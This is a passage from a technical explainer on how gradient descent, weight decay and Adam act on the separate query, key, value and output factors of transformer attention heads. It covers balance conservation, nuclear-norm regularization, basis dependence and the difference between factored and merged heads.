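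## How training acts on the separate factors

Training updates the stored entries of a head's factors, not their products directly, and two pairs of factors with the same product can receive very different updates. The choice between such pairs may therefore affect what a head learns, even though it doesn't affect what the head computes.

### What one training step does to the product

The gradient of the loss states how much the loss rises per unit of increase in each weight. Gradient descent multiplies it by a small number η, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. Let G be the gradient with respect to W_QK, a d_model × d_model matrix. A small change in the factors changes the product by dW_Qᵀ W_K + W_Qᵀ dW_K, so the loss changes by

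dL = tr(Gᵀ dW_Qᵀ W_K) + tr(Gᵀ W_Qᵀ dW_K)

The matrices that multiply dW_Q and dW_K are the gradients of the two factors:

∂L/∂W_Q = W_K Gᵀ  and  ∂L/∂W_K = W_Q G

Each factor's gradient contains the other factor. After one step, the new product is

(W_Q − η W_K Gᵀ)ᵀ (W_K − η W_Q G) = W_QK − η (W_Qᵀ W_Q G + G W_Kᵀ W_K) + η² G W_QKᵀ G

The η² term depends only on the product and G, and is negligible for small steps. The middle term is what makes the factors matter, because W_QK does not determine W_Qᵀ W_Q or W_Kᵀ W_K. Multiplying the keys by c and dividing the queries by c turns the middle term into

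−η (c⁻² W_Qᵀ W_Q G + c² G W_Kᵀ W_K)

A head with d_model = d_head = 1 shows the effect on speed. Let W_Q = a and W_K = b, with loss ½(ab − 2)². Both pairs in the table have product 1, so G = ab − 2 = −1 for both.

| | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients for a and b | −1, −1 | −0.1, −10 |
| Product after one step, η = 0.01 | 1.02 | 2.00 |
| Product after one step, η = 0.03 | 1.06 | 4.00 |

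With η = 0.01, the uneven pair reaches the target in one step, while the even pair covers 2% of the distance. With η = 0.03, the uneven pair overshoots and doubles its error, while the even pair still improves.

The direction of learning can differ too. Take d_model = 2 and d_head = 1, with W_Q = W_K = [1 0], and suppose G has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The step then changes the product by −ηG. If we triple W_K and divide W_Q by 3, the scores stay the same, but the step changes the product by −η times the matrix with rows (0, 1/9) and (9, 0). The rescaled head learns to read a new direction for its queries 81 times as fast as a new direction for its keys.

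Part of G has no effect on the gradient of either factor. W_Q G does not depend on any part of G whose columns are perpendicular to the rows of W_Q, and W_K Gᵀ does not depend on any part whose rows are perpendicular to the rows of W_K. A change that would need a new query direction and a new key direction at once meets both conditions, so neither product includes it. In GPT-2 small, such changes account for 704 × 704 of the 768 × 768 dimensions of G, or 84%. The head can still acquire a new pair of directions, but only over several steps.

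### A balance that gradient descent preserves

Training in very small steps approaches gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously against the gradient:

dW_Q/dt = −W_K Gᵀ  and  dW_K/dt = −W_Q G

The product rule then gives

d(W_Q W_Qᵀ)/dt = −W_K Gᵀ W_Qᵀ − W_Q G W_Kᵀ

d(W_K W_Kᵀ)/dt = −W_Q G W_Kᵀ − W_K Gᵀ W_Qᵀ

The right-hand sides are equal, so the difference

D = W_Q W_Qᵀ − W_K W_Kᵀ

stays constant throughout training. This holds whatever G is, and so for every loss and every sequence of training texts. Zhao and colleagues trace this law to work on networks without nonlinear layers by Arora and colleagues and by Du and colleagues, both from 2018. They also cite a 2023 proof that a product of two matrices has no other independent conserved quantities under gradient flow.

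D is a symmetric 64 × 64 matrix in GPT-2 small, so training preserves 2,080 numbers for each head's QK product. The m-th diagonal entry of D is the squared length of row m of W_Q minus that of row m of W_K. The same law holds for W_Oᵀ W_O − W_V W_Vᵀ on the output side. With RoPE, the query-key calculation works only for the sum of D's two diagonal entries in each pair of coordinates, which leaves 32 numbers.

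In the scalar example, D = a² − b² is 0 for the even pair and 99.99 for the uneven one. Under gradient flow, the even pair ends at a = b = 1.41 and the uneven pair near a = 10, b = 0.2. An imbalance in the starting weights therefore persists through training.

Weight decay changes this. It pulls every weight towards zero at a rate λ, which adds −λW_Q and −λW_K to the two equations of motion. The extra terms in the derivatives of W_Q W_Qᵀ and W_K W_Kᵀ are −2λ W_Q W_Qᵀ and −2λ W_K W_Kᵀ, so

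dD/dt = −2λD  and therefore  D(t) = e^(−2λt) D(0)

The imbalance shrinks exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on the loss. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, it halves about every 12,000 steps. Weight decay therefore drives the factors toward balance, where W_Q W_Qᵀ = W_K W_Kᵀ. Balanced factors have the smallest sum of squared entries of any factors with the same product, and that sum is twice the product's nuclear norm.

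Balanced factors match the standard form in TransformerLens up to a rotation of head space. If W_Q W_Qᵀ and W_K W_Kᵀ both equal a matrix P, rotating head space to the eigenvectors of P makes the rows of each factor orthogonal. Row n of each factor then has length √σ_n, where σ_n is the nth singular value of their product. Any two balanced pairs of full-rank factors with the same product differ only by an orthogonal matrix M, so for a head of dimension 64, balance reduces the freedom of the queries and keys from 4,096 dimensions to 2,016.

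Balance also removes the objection to the products-only view, at least for gradient flow. If D = 0, then

W_QK W_QKᵀ = W_Qᵀ (W_K W_Kᵀ) W_Q = (W_Qᵀ W_Q)²

so W_Qᵀ W_Q is the matrix square root of W_QK W_QKᵀ. Likewise, W_Kᵀ W_K is the square root of W_QKᵀ W_QK. The product now determines its own motion. The component of G along the pair of singular directions u_i and v_j moves the product at a speed proportional to σ_i + σ_j, so a head strengthens the directions it already uses faster than it acquires new ones.

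This may explain why the simple score based on ‖W_Q′ W_O‖ did better than the composition score in Yamagiwa and colleagues' test, even though the simple score depends on the coordinates of head space. Rotating those coordinates does not change it. If both heads have balanced factors, it depends only on the products of those factors, and it weights each direction by the square root of its singular value.

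### How balanced real heads are

The paired matrices in trained models are nearly balanced in overall size. *Same Function, Different Gradients* measured the ratio between their norms for every head in eight public models, seven for text and one for images. For queries and keys, the median ratio averaged 1.02 across the models, and the largest was 1.19. For values and outputs, the figures were 1.09 and 1.43.

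The same work fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews for three epochs and found no change in the overall ratios to three decimal places. It describes these results as consistent with the conservation law, since common starting weights are small and roughly balanced. However, a short run at a low learning rate is weak evidence about pretraining. A norm ratio also tests only one of the 2,080 numbers in D, so a head could have equal norms overall while its queries are large in one coordinate and its keys in another.

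Unlike gradient flow, real training takes finite steps, and each one adds η²(W_K GᵀG W_Kᵀ − W_Q GGᵀ W_Qᵀ) to D. In the scalar case, this multiplies D by 1 − η²G², which slowly balances the factors if the steps are not too large. Zhao and colleagues also describe experiments in which the imbalance fell exponentially at large learning rates, and theoretical work that found a bias towards balance in stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small random sample of the data.

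### A test based on generalization bounds

The noise in stochastic gradient descent could also make some products more likely than others because of how the factors represent them. Aladrah and Anselmi (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds on Quotient Parameter Spaces*, derive such a preference and test it on a single attention head. A PAC-Bayes bound is a guarantee about a model's error on new data. It combines the error on the training data with a penalty for the distance between the distribution of trained weights and a prior distribution chosen without looking at the training data. The bound is tighter when the prior is closer to where training ends.

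The head had d_head = 8 and learned to imitate a fixed head of the same form over 100,000 steps of plain stochastic gradient descent without weight decay. Aladrah and Anselmi compared a neutral Gaussian prior with one that includes the predicted preference, using 40 runs. With the widest prior (standard deviation 20), including the preference reduced the distance by 1.09% and the bound by 0.43%, from 0.3013 to 0.3000. With the three narrowest priors, including it increased the distance.

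This is weak evidence that training favours particular products, because the benefit depended on the width of the prior and was largest at the extreme end of the range. Aladrah and Anselmi also rescaled each coordinate of the trained head to give its query and key rows equal length before fitting the distribution, so the experiment does not test whether training balances the factors by itself.

### Gradient size as a measure of importance

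Engineers also use gradients to decide which heads a model can do without. A common method ranks heads by the size of the gradients of their weights and removes those at the bottom. But if we multiply a head's W_Q by c and divide its W_K by c, the gradient of W_Q shrinks by the factor c and that of W_K grows by the same factor. With α and β as the squared gradient norms of W_Q and W_K before the change, the squared size of the two gradients together is

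S(c)² = α/c² + βc²

This has no upper limit, and each head has its own c. *Same Function, Different Gradients* proves that suitable values of c can put the heads in any order if none of the gradients involved is zero. On DistilBERT, it reverses the ranking of the 12 heads in one layer using scales between 0.16 and 4.5, without changing any prediction.

The main experiments rescaled the heads in 66 cases, each consisting of one layer of a language model and either its query-key or its value-output pair. The models were fine-tuned versions of DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with 12 heads per layer, and the scales ranged from 0.125 to 10. No predicted label changed. The median overlap between the three top-ranked heads before and after rescaling was one head. Choosing three heads at random both times would give an average overlap of 0.75 heads, so rescaling preserved little of the original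 ranking.

Milder rescaling did less damage. The table shows averages over 324 cases with DistilBERT. The last column shows how much rescaling increased the change in the product from one gradient step, to first order in η.

| Range of scales | Overlap of the top three heads | Growth of the product's step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 79% | 1.7 × |
| 0.25 to 4 | 61% | 4.4 × |
| 0.125 to 10 | 51% | 16.7 × |

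Similar instability appeared in an image model, GPT-2 medium and large, and TinyLlama. Predictions changed only in one layer of GPT-2 large, where rounding errors altered 0.05% of the predicted tokens.

The effect on pruning varied widely. In the worst case, two versions of an ELECTRA model gave the same predictions on film reviews before pruning. The method removed 22 of the 144 heads from each, and the two sets of removed heads differed in four heads. One pruned model was 94.8% accurate and the other 50.9%, because the less accurate one had lost every head in its last layer. In RoBERTa, scales between 0.5 and 2 produced a gap of 18 percentage points on a paraphrase test, but less than one point on film reviews.

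Ordinary training would not produce the wider ranges. Balancing the norms in the eight public models requires scales only between 0.84 and 1.08, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* presents the range from 0.125 to 10 as a stress test. However, some compression tools rescale paired weights without changing the model's function, and a later pruning step would then use the altered gradients. Balancing each pair's norms before computing the gradients led to the same choice of heads for both versions of every model, but did not guarantee that the choice was good.

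To remove every dependence on M, it is better to measure the part of G that the factors can express. Let P_Q and P_K be the projections onto the spaces spanned by the rows of W_Q and W_K. The norm of

P_Q G + G P_K − P_Q G P_K

depends only on the product and the loss. *Same Function, Different Gradients* shows how to compute it from the two factor gradients and two d_head × d_head matrices, without forming G.

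### Why Adam prefers particular axes

Most language models train with Adam or a variant of it, not with plain gradient descent. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of its gradient and a running average v of its squared gradient, and moves the weight by roughly

−η m / √v

after a correction for the first few steps. Dividing by √v gives weights with small gradients about the same step size as weights with large ones. On the first step, the ratio is simply the sign of the gradient.

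Adam's update rule depends on the choice of axes in head space. Suppose a head has two coordinates and the gradient for one column of W_K is (3, 1). Adam's first step then points along −(1, 1). If we rotate head space by 45 degrees, and rotate W_Q to match, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83) and Adam's first step again points along −(1, 1). In the original coordinates, this step points along −(1, 0), which is 45 degrees away from the step without the rotation. Gradient descent would move along −(3, 1) in the original coordinates either way.

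Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, uses this to test training algorithms. An algorithm passes if rotating the starting weights simply rotates the whole training path. Gradient descent passes, with or without momentum, and so does a version of Adam that divides every weight's update by the same number. Standard Adam fails because it squares each coordinate of the gradient, and squaring and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. The only rotations or reflections that preserve its behaviour are those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs. The table applies these results to a head without RoPE.

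| Change of basis | Output of the head | Gradient descent on the product | Adam on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder coordinates or flip signs | Same | Same | Same |
| Rotate in any other way | Same | Same | Different |
| Stretch or shear | Same | Different | Different |

Adam also reacts to rescaling, though less strongly than gradient descent. Multiplying the keys by c barely changes the size of Adam's steps in W_Q, so those steps move the product c times as far, whereas gradient descent would move it c² times as far. *Same Function, Different Gradients* reports a test on one layer of RoBERTa with AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay. After rescaling, one step moved the value-output product 3.5 times as far, and the cosine between the new and old directions was only 0.68. With balanced norms, the step was nearly its original size and the cosine was 0.995.

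### Evidence from trained networks

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected in 2023 that Adam made single coordinates of the residual stream stand out. Other researchers then rotated all the parameters of a network. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that Adam performed significantly worse when training a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model in randomly rotated coordinates than in the usual ones. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, also found that random rotations made Adam worse at training transformers, although some structured rotations preserved or improved its performance. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) attributes this sensitivity to Adam's separate step size for each coordinate.

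These results suggest that the usual coordinates suit Adam well, but they cannot show whether the axes of head space matter, because random rotations of all parameters mix weights from different parts of the network.

Singh's experiment addressed head space by training copies of a transformer that differed only by a rotation inside each head, so they began as the same function. The control models differed by a random disturbance of about one part in ten million. Under Adam, the rotated copies separated at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as the controls. By the end of training, the Frobenius norm of the difference between their QK products was 56% of the size of the products. Under gradient descent and the shared-number version of Adam, the rotated copies stayed as close as rounding errors allowed.

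The coordinates of head space therefore influence what Adam learns, but a single coordinate of a trained head need not have a meaning. Random starting weights have no preferred direction in head space, so the rotated copy is as typical a start as the original, and the two models may have learned equally good solutions. Jin and colleagues' measurements are some evidence against strong alignment between features and the axes, because GPT-2 lacked the concentration of very large query and key coordinates found in models with RoPE. A direct test would compare the distribution of each key coordinate over many texts before and after a random rotation. If training aligned features with the axes, the coordinates should be near zero more often before the rotation.

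Singh also measured the effect of the axes on a simpler problem, recovering a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from a limited number of measurements. Many matrices fit the measurements exactly, so the training algorithm determines which one is found. Adam's error, the distance from the hidden matrix relative to that matrix's size, stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at five learning rates. Gradually replacing the separate step scale for each weight with one shared scale lowered the error from 0.57 to 0.20. A variant that kept unequal step sizes but treated all rotations of the inner space alike closed only about 30% of that gap. Adam's dependence on the inner axes therefore explains part of its higher error here, and its unequal step sizes seem to explain much of the rest.

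### Training with sparse weights

Training can also be designed to give the coordinates of a head separate meanings. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which nearly all weights are zero by zeroing all but the largest entries of each weight matrix after each training step.

The number of nonzero entries depends on the basis. In the running example, W_Q and W_K have 8 nonzero entries in total. The shear M raises the count to 10 without changing any score. A limit on nonzero entries therefore favours the original factors, although both pairs are the same head in the products-only view. Rotating head space also usually turns some zeros into nonzero entries, so the only changes of basis that always preserve the count are reordering the coordinates and rescaling each one.

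One head in these models helps close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A key coordinate responds to both kinds of quotation mark, and a value coordinate is positive for one kind and negative for the other. The query at the final token is roughly constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. Someone can follow this computation by reading single coordinates of the queries, keys and values.

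When a head uses just one query-key coordinate, the product has rank 1, so it alone determines the query and key directions up to scale, and its SVD returns them. Sparsity adds information when a head uses several coordinates, because the product can then be factored in many ways and the limit on nonzero entries favours one of them. Unlike an SVD, the sparsity limit doesn't require the directions to be perpendicular.

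These sparse models are easier to read, but they need much more computation than ordinary models to reach the same performance. Gao and colleagues also limited how many internal activations could be nonzero at once, and this makes the coordinate axes a preferred basis too. Their results show that training can make the coordinates of head space readable, but an ordinary model's coordinates may still be arbitrary mixtures.

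## Training two factors compared with training one merged matrix

Theoretical papers on attention often replace W_Qᵀ W_K with one trainable matrix W, which simplifies the training equations because the gradient no longer depends on a second factor. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, call the substitution common. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, list five studies that merge W_O and W_V in the same way, on the grounds that the merged model can represent the same functions.

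A 768 × 768 matrix trained directly can have rank 768, but the product of the two factors in a GPT-2 small head has rank at most 64, so the merged form can represent matrices that the factored form can't. Even if d_head equals d_model, so that both forms can represent every matrix, training can lead them to different matrices. The main reason is an identity that links the size of two factors to the nuclear norm of their product.

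### Weight decay on two factors

Weight decay on the factors acts like an extra term (λ/2)(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²) in the loss. Many pairs of factors have the same product W, and the smallest value of this term over all of them is λ times the nuclear norm:

min ½(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²) = ‖W‖_*,  over all factors with W_Qᵀ W_K = W

To prove this, write the SVD as W = U S Vᵀ, keeping only the nonzero singular values. Then S = Uᵀ W V, and the nuclear norm is the trace of S:

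‖W‖_* = tr(Uᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K V) = tr((W_Q U)ᵀ (W_K V))

The trace on the right is the sum of the products of matching entries of W_Q U and W_K V. Any two numbers satisfy ab ≤ ½(a² + b²), because (a − b)² is never negative. Applying this to every pair of entries gives

‖W‖_* ≤ ½(‖W_Q U‖² + ‖W_K V‖²) ≤ ½(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²)

The last step holds because each row of W_Q U lists the components of a row of W_Q along perpendicular unit vectors, so its norm is at most that row's norm. The standard form W_Q = √S Uᵀ, W_K = √S Vᵀ reaches the bound, since the squared norm of each factor is the sum of the singular values. Factors reach the bound exactly when they are balanced, meaning W_Q W_Qᵀ = W_K W_Kᵀ. The proof requires d_head to be at least the rank of W, and it also works for W_O and W_V.

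If the model has a single matrix W, weight decay instead adds (λ/2)‖W‖², which is λ/2 times the sum of the squared singular values. This penalty pulls a singular value σ towards zero with strength λσ, so it pulls 1,000 times less on a singular value of 0.01 than on one of 10. The nuclear norm penalty pulls on both with the same strength λ, so it can push small singular values all the way to zero and lower the rank.

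Suppose the training data fix every entry except z in the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, z). The squared nuclear norm of a 2 × 2 matrix is the sum of its squared entries plus twice the absolute value of its determinant, which here is 3 + z² + 2|z − 1|. This is smallest at z = 1, whereas the Frobenius norm is smallest at z = 0.

| z | Singular values | Rank | Merged penalty, ½‖W‖² | Factored penalty, ‖W‖_* |
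|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62, 0.62 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Weight decay on W therefore leaves the unknown entry at 0, while weight decay on the factors fills it in from the pattern of the other three entries.

The identity is old, and mathematicians have long used it to recover matrices from a few known entries. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, extended it from the lowest point of the loss to every point where training can stop. At such a point, the gradients including decay are zero, so

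λW_Q = −W_K Gᵀ  and  λW_K = −W_Q G

Multiplying the first equation on the right by W_Qᵀ and the second by W_Kᵀ gives

λW_Q W_Qᵀ = −W_K Gᵀ W_Qᵀ  and  λW_K W_Kᵀ = −W_Q G W_Kᵀ

The right-hand sides are transposes of each other, and the left-hand sides are symmetric, so all four expressions are equal and the factors are balanced. Kobayashi and colleagues proved that, for any differentiable loss L, a pair of factors is a local minimum of the decayed loss exactly when it is balanced and its product is a local minimum of L(W) + λ‖W‖_* among matrices of rank at most d_head. They also proved that under gradient flow the two losses approach each other exponentially fast, as long as the factors stay bounded, because decay removes the imbalance at that rate. The pressure towards low rank therefore starts well before training converges.

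They worked out a simple case in full. The product has to match a target matrix T, with squared error, and the inputs have uncorrelated components of equal variance. For each singular value s of T, the factored model minimizes ½(σ − s)² + λσ, and the merged model minimizes ½(σ − s)² + ½λσ². The solutions are

factored: σ = s − λ if s > λ, otherwise 0

merged: σ = s / (1 + λ)

For a 2 × 2 target with singular values 3 and 0.5, this gives:

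| λ | Factored | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9 and 0.4 | 2.73 and 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 and 0 | 2 and 0.33 |
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 1.5 and 0.25 |

The merged model shrinks both singular values but never loses one, however strong the decay.

### The effect in trained transformers

Real training differs from this theory because AdamW applies weight decay separately from its rescaled gradient steps. Kobayashi and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, AdamW settles at the same points as training on a loss with a penalty of a different strength. They also tested the prediction on trained networks, varying weight decay only in the attention layers.

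They measured rank by pseudo-rank, the smallest fraction of a matrix's singular values that adds up to at least 95% of their sum. If a matrix has 64 singular values and the largest 32 are needed to reach 95%, its pseudo-rank is 0.5. They trained a two-layer network to recall pairs of tokens, a 125-million-parameter language model on the Pile, and a Vision Transformer on ImageNet. In all three, the pseudo-rank of both products fell as weight decay rose. A weight decay of 0.1, the value reported for GPT-3, LLaMA and Llama 2, lowered it noticeably compared with no decay.

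The lower rank did not greatly affect the language model's performance. The table gives its perplexity after training on 10 billion tokens. MLP decay is the weight decay on the layers between the attention layers.

| Attention decay | MLP decay 0 | MLP decay 0.1 | MLP decay 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.72 | 11.63 |
| 0.01 | 12.01 | 11.71 | 11.65 |
| 0.025 | 11.98 | 11.68 | 11.62 |
| 0.1 | 11.92 | 11.67 | 11.52 |
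| 0.25 | 12.02 | 11.70 | 11.58 |

An attention decay of 0.1 was best at every MLP decay, but it improved perplexity by only about 0.1 or less, with standard errors of up to 0.05. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that some pressure towards low rank helps this model and too much harms it. But weight decay also shrinks the weights, which could explain the results too. Every model in the experiment had separate factors, so training a merged model with the same decay would help to distinguish the two effects.

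They also examined the trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In the first head of each layer, matching rows of W_Q and W_K had nearly the same length, and so did matching rows of W_V and columns of W_O. Across all heads, half the sum of the squared factor norms almost equalled the nuclear norm of the product. This is a stricter test of balance than comparing the overall norms of the two factors, because half the sum equals the nuclear norm only if the factors are balanced in every direction. The balance between W_Q and W_K is somewhat surprising, because Llama 2 uses RoPE, which rules out most of the changes of basis that would balance a head without changing its output. Balance shows that weight decay on the factors amounts to a nuclear norm penalty, but not how much that penalty lowered the rank of Llama 2's products.

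### Training without weight decay

Factoring can favour low rank even without any penalty. In *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a single head that sorts sequences into two classes. A fixed vector turns the head's output into a prediction, and training changes only the query and key matrices. Each training sequence has one optimal token, which is the best evidence for the right class. The loss falls as the head attends more exclusively to that token, but it would reach its lowest possible value only with infinite attention scores. The weights therefore grow forever, and training determines the direction in which they grow.

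Sheen and colleagues proved that W_Qᵀ W_K grows in the direction of the solution to this problem:

minimize ‖W‖_* so that every optimal token scores at least 1 more than each other token in its sequence

Tarzanagh and colleagues found in 2023 that gradient descent on a merged matrix leads to a different solution, which minimizes the Frobenius norm under the same constraints. They also suggested that training separate factors would minimize the nuclear norm, but they did not analyze the training itself.

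For example, let W be a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries β_1 and β_2, and suppose the only training sequence has two tokens whose scores differ by β_1 + 0.9 β_2. Among the values of (β_1, β_2) that make this difference 1, (0.55, 0.50) has the smallest Frobenius norm and (1, 0) has the smallest nuclear norm.

Because the loss depends only on the difference, the gradient always pushes β_2 with 0.9 times the force on β_1. A merged matrix starting from zero simply adds up these pushes, so β_2 stays at 0.9 β_1 throughout. If W is the product of two diagonal factors, the formulas in Sheen and colleagues' proof give

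β_1 = w² sinh(2τ)  and  β_2 = w² sinh(1.8τ)

where τ is the total push on β_1 so far and w sets the size of the starting weights. For large τ, the ratio β_2 / β_1 is about e^(−0.2τ), which tends to zero. Each entry grows faster the larger it already is, so a small lead becomes a large one.

Training approaches this limit slowly, however. With w = 0.01, β_2 is still 28% of β_1 when the scores differ by 20, even though the wrong token then receives only about two billionths of the attention. Smaller starting weights make β_2/β_1 smaller at the same score difference. Finite training therefore moves the factored head towards low rank but may not bring it close to the theorem's solution.

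The theorem also makes strong assumptions. The head dimension must be at least d_model, the tokens other than the optimal one must all be equally bad evidence, the loss must start low enough, and the direction of W must converge. For matrices that are not diagonal, the optimal tokens of different sequences must also be perpendicular, each sequence's query must be parallel to its optimal token, and the starting weights must line up with these directions. Heads in language models have a dimension smaller than d_model, and text is unlikely to satisfy the assumptions about the data.

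Huang and colleagues proved a similar contrast for values and outputs under the next-token prediction loss used to train language models. Gradient descent on a merged W_OV leads to the smallest Frobenius norm. With separate W_O and W_V, any limit satisfies the optimality conditions of a nuclear norm problem. This guarantee is weaker because a point can satisfy those conditions without being optimal. Their proof holds the attention weights fixed.

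### Which form generalizes better

If a task has a low-rank solution, a preference for low rank should help a model learn it from fewer examples. Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues calculated the size of this benefit in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025). In their model, a hidden head whose product has rank p_0 generates noisy answers from random Gaussian tokens, and a second head learns to imitate it from n examples. Because the learning head has W_Q = W_K, its product is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so its nuclear norm is exactly ‖W_Q‖². Weight decay on W_Q is therefore a nuclear norm penalty from the first step.

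The factored head was compared with a merged head that learns a symmetric matrix directly, with decay on its entries. With a hidden rank of 5% of d_model and the decay tuned separately for each model, the factored head had lower test error at every number of examples. Simulations with Adam at d_model = 100 matched the calculations. When the hidden rank p_0 is much smaller than d_model, the factored head needs on the order of d_model × p_0 examples, while the merged head needs on the order of d_model². For d_model = 768 and p_0 = 8, these are about 6,000 and 590,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

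The rank limit does not explain this advantage. In the calculations, every head dimension above a certain threshold gives the same test error, including d_head = d_model, where nothing limits the rank. The advantage comes instead from how the penalty acts on the eigenvalues. Boncoraglio and colleagues found that the learned product has the same distribution of eigenvalues as

η · ReLU(S_0 + δZ − εI)

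where S_0 is the hidden product, Z is a random symmetric matrix, and ReLU acts on the eigenvalues. The number δ measures the noise due to having few examples, ε is a threshold that grows with the decay, and η is an overall scale. Directions that are weaker than the threshold disappear, as they did in the simple case of matching a target matrix. More examples lower the threshold, so the head learns the strongest directions first and weaker ones later. If the hidden eigenvalues fall in proportion to i^(−0.75), where i is their position in the ranking, the avoidable part of the test error falls like n^(−1/3) with the best decay. Halving it therefore takes eight times as many examples.

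Part of the advantage may also come from the factored head's correct built-in assumption that the hidden head has no negative eigenvalues, which the merged matrix can have. Boncoraglio and colleagues present their formulas as claims supported by proof sketches and simulations, and their comparison covers only low-rank tasks. They expect separate query and key matrices to behave similarly but did not analyse them.

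The same preference can lead a model to conclusions that the data do not support. Suppose a model learns that Alice lives in Paris, Alice speaks French and Raul lives in Paris. If it then predicts that Raul speaks French, it is doing what Huang and colleagues call out-of-context reasoning, drawing an implication that the training data never stated. The 2 × 2 matrix with the unknown entry z can represent this case, with columns for Alice and Raul, rows for Paris and French, and z as the score that links Raul to French. Setting z = 1 gives the right answer here. But if the second fact is instead that Alice codes in Java, the same rule predicts that Raul codes in Java, which is a hallucination.

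Huang and colleagues tested this with a one-layer, one-head model without a softmax. They trained it on 80 subjects in 20 groups of four. The subjects in each group shared one fact (such as a city) and one implication (such as a language). The training data included the fact for every subject but the implication for only one subject in each group. A model with separate W_O and W_V and a model with a merged W_OV both fitted the training data perfectly. Only the factored model predicted the 60 missing implications, and it did so even with d_head = 4.

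The merged model learns nothing that distinguishes one possible implication from another for a subject whose implication it has not seen. Huang and colleagues proved that, starting from equal weights, its test loss never falls below the logarithm of the number of implications, which is about 3.0 for 20. For the factored model, they proved that a solution of the nuclear norm problem scores the right implication above every alternative by at least

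min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

where m_train and m_test are the numbers of subjects in a group with and without a stated implication. Here the bound is √(1/3) ≈ 0.58, on a scale where the corresponding difference for the training data is at least 1. Because the bound depends on the ratio, a few examples can be enough. Both versions of the model can represent the same functions when d_head is at least d_model, so the difference comes from training. Both also have a merged query-key matrix, which Huang and colleagues adopted from earlier theoretical work.

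In this experiment, factoring determined whether the model drew the inference. The inference counts as generalization if the two facts are really related and as hallucination if they are not.

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. They measured the rank of the correct implication among ten candidates, where 0 is the top rank. For real pairs of cities and languages, the average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13. For invented associations, such as sports with kinds of music, it ranged from 0.15 to 4.55. A model that knew only which five candidates were implications would average 2. The models did better than that in 17 of 20 tests, so they usually learned the invented link, though less reliably than the real one. These results show that large models draw such inferences, but they don't show that factoring is the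 cause, because all five models have separate factors.

### When merging makes no difference

Merging can be harmless if the question concerns only the attention pattern. Lavie and colleagues studied how a head learns to attend to the previous token, as the first-layer head in an induction circuit does. They used a Bayesian approach rather than following training step by step. This approach starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over random weights, and calculates how the data change it. They report that if d_model is much larger than the text length L, one merged Gaussian matrix and two Gaussian factors give the same prior over attention patterns. The data change this prior in the same way for both forms, so the final distributions also agree.

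A likely reason is that the score from two random factors is a sum of random terms, one for each dimension of head space. Such a sum is nearly Gaussian when it has many terms, and the score from a merged Gaussian matrix is also Gaussian. This argument requires both the head dimension and d_model to be large.

The condition is restrictive for language models. GPT-2 small can read 1,024 tokens at once, which is more than its d_model of 768, though short texts come closer to meeting the condition. Lavie and colleagues also point out that the prior over the product W_QK still differs between the two forms. For example, the singular values of a product of two random square matrices are more unequal than those of one random matrix. Their result therefore supports merging the factors to study which attention patterns emerge, but not to study the rank or singular values of the product.

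The result also reveals little about the order in which gradient descent learns things, because the Bayesian calculation depends on the data and the prior but not on the path training takes. In Lavie and colleagues' merged model with a softmax, the copying pattern appears abruptly at about 300 training sequences. Without the softmax, the head first attends equally to all tokens and then gradually changes to copying. According to Huang and colleagues, a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues found that factoring can also change how learning progresses in a related task, where a model infers a rule from examples in its prompt. The merged models' loss dropped abruptly, while the factored models learned in stages, adding one direction at a time.

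### Training the product directly

Another reason to merge the factors is to make training simpler or faster. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* argues that the redundant directions in the factors may waste computation or slow down training. One remedy it proposes is to train with the basis-independent quantities W_Qᵀ W_K and W_O W_V. The other is to remove from each update the part that only changes coordinates. The proposal is mathematical, and the paper trains no models and makes no claims about speed or accuracy. For queries and keys, it treats only shared rotations as redundant, but training with the product removes the whole freedom to choose M.

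Removing the redundant part of an update, which changes the factors but not their product, also affects training. The gradient has no such part, because moving in those directions doesn't change the loss. Weight decay has one whenever the factors are unbalanced, and that part balances them. An optimizer that removed it would preserve any imbalance, so decay on the factors would no longer approach a nuclear norm penalty on the product.

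Replacing the factors with a free d_model × d_model matrix also changes the model family, because it removes the rank limit. A theorem about the free matrix may therefore predict attention patterns that a head cannot produce.

W must have rank at most 64 to stay within the set of matrices that the two factors can represent, but ordinary gradient descent does not enforce that limit. The gradient G can have rank up to 768, so a single step W − ηG can turn a rank-64 matrix into a full-rank one. Restoring the limit requires discarding all but the 64 largest singular values after each step, which takes extra computation. Training the factors avoids this because their product always has rank at most 64.

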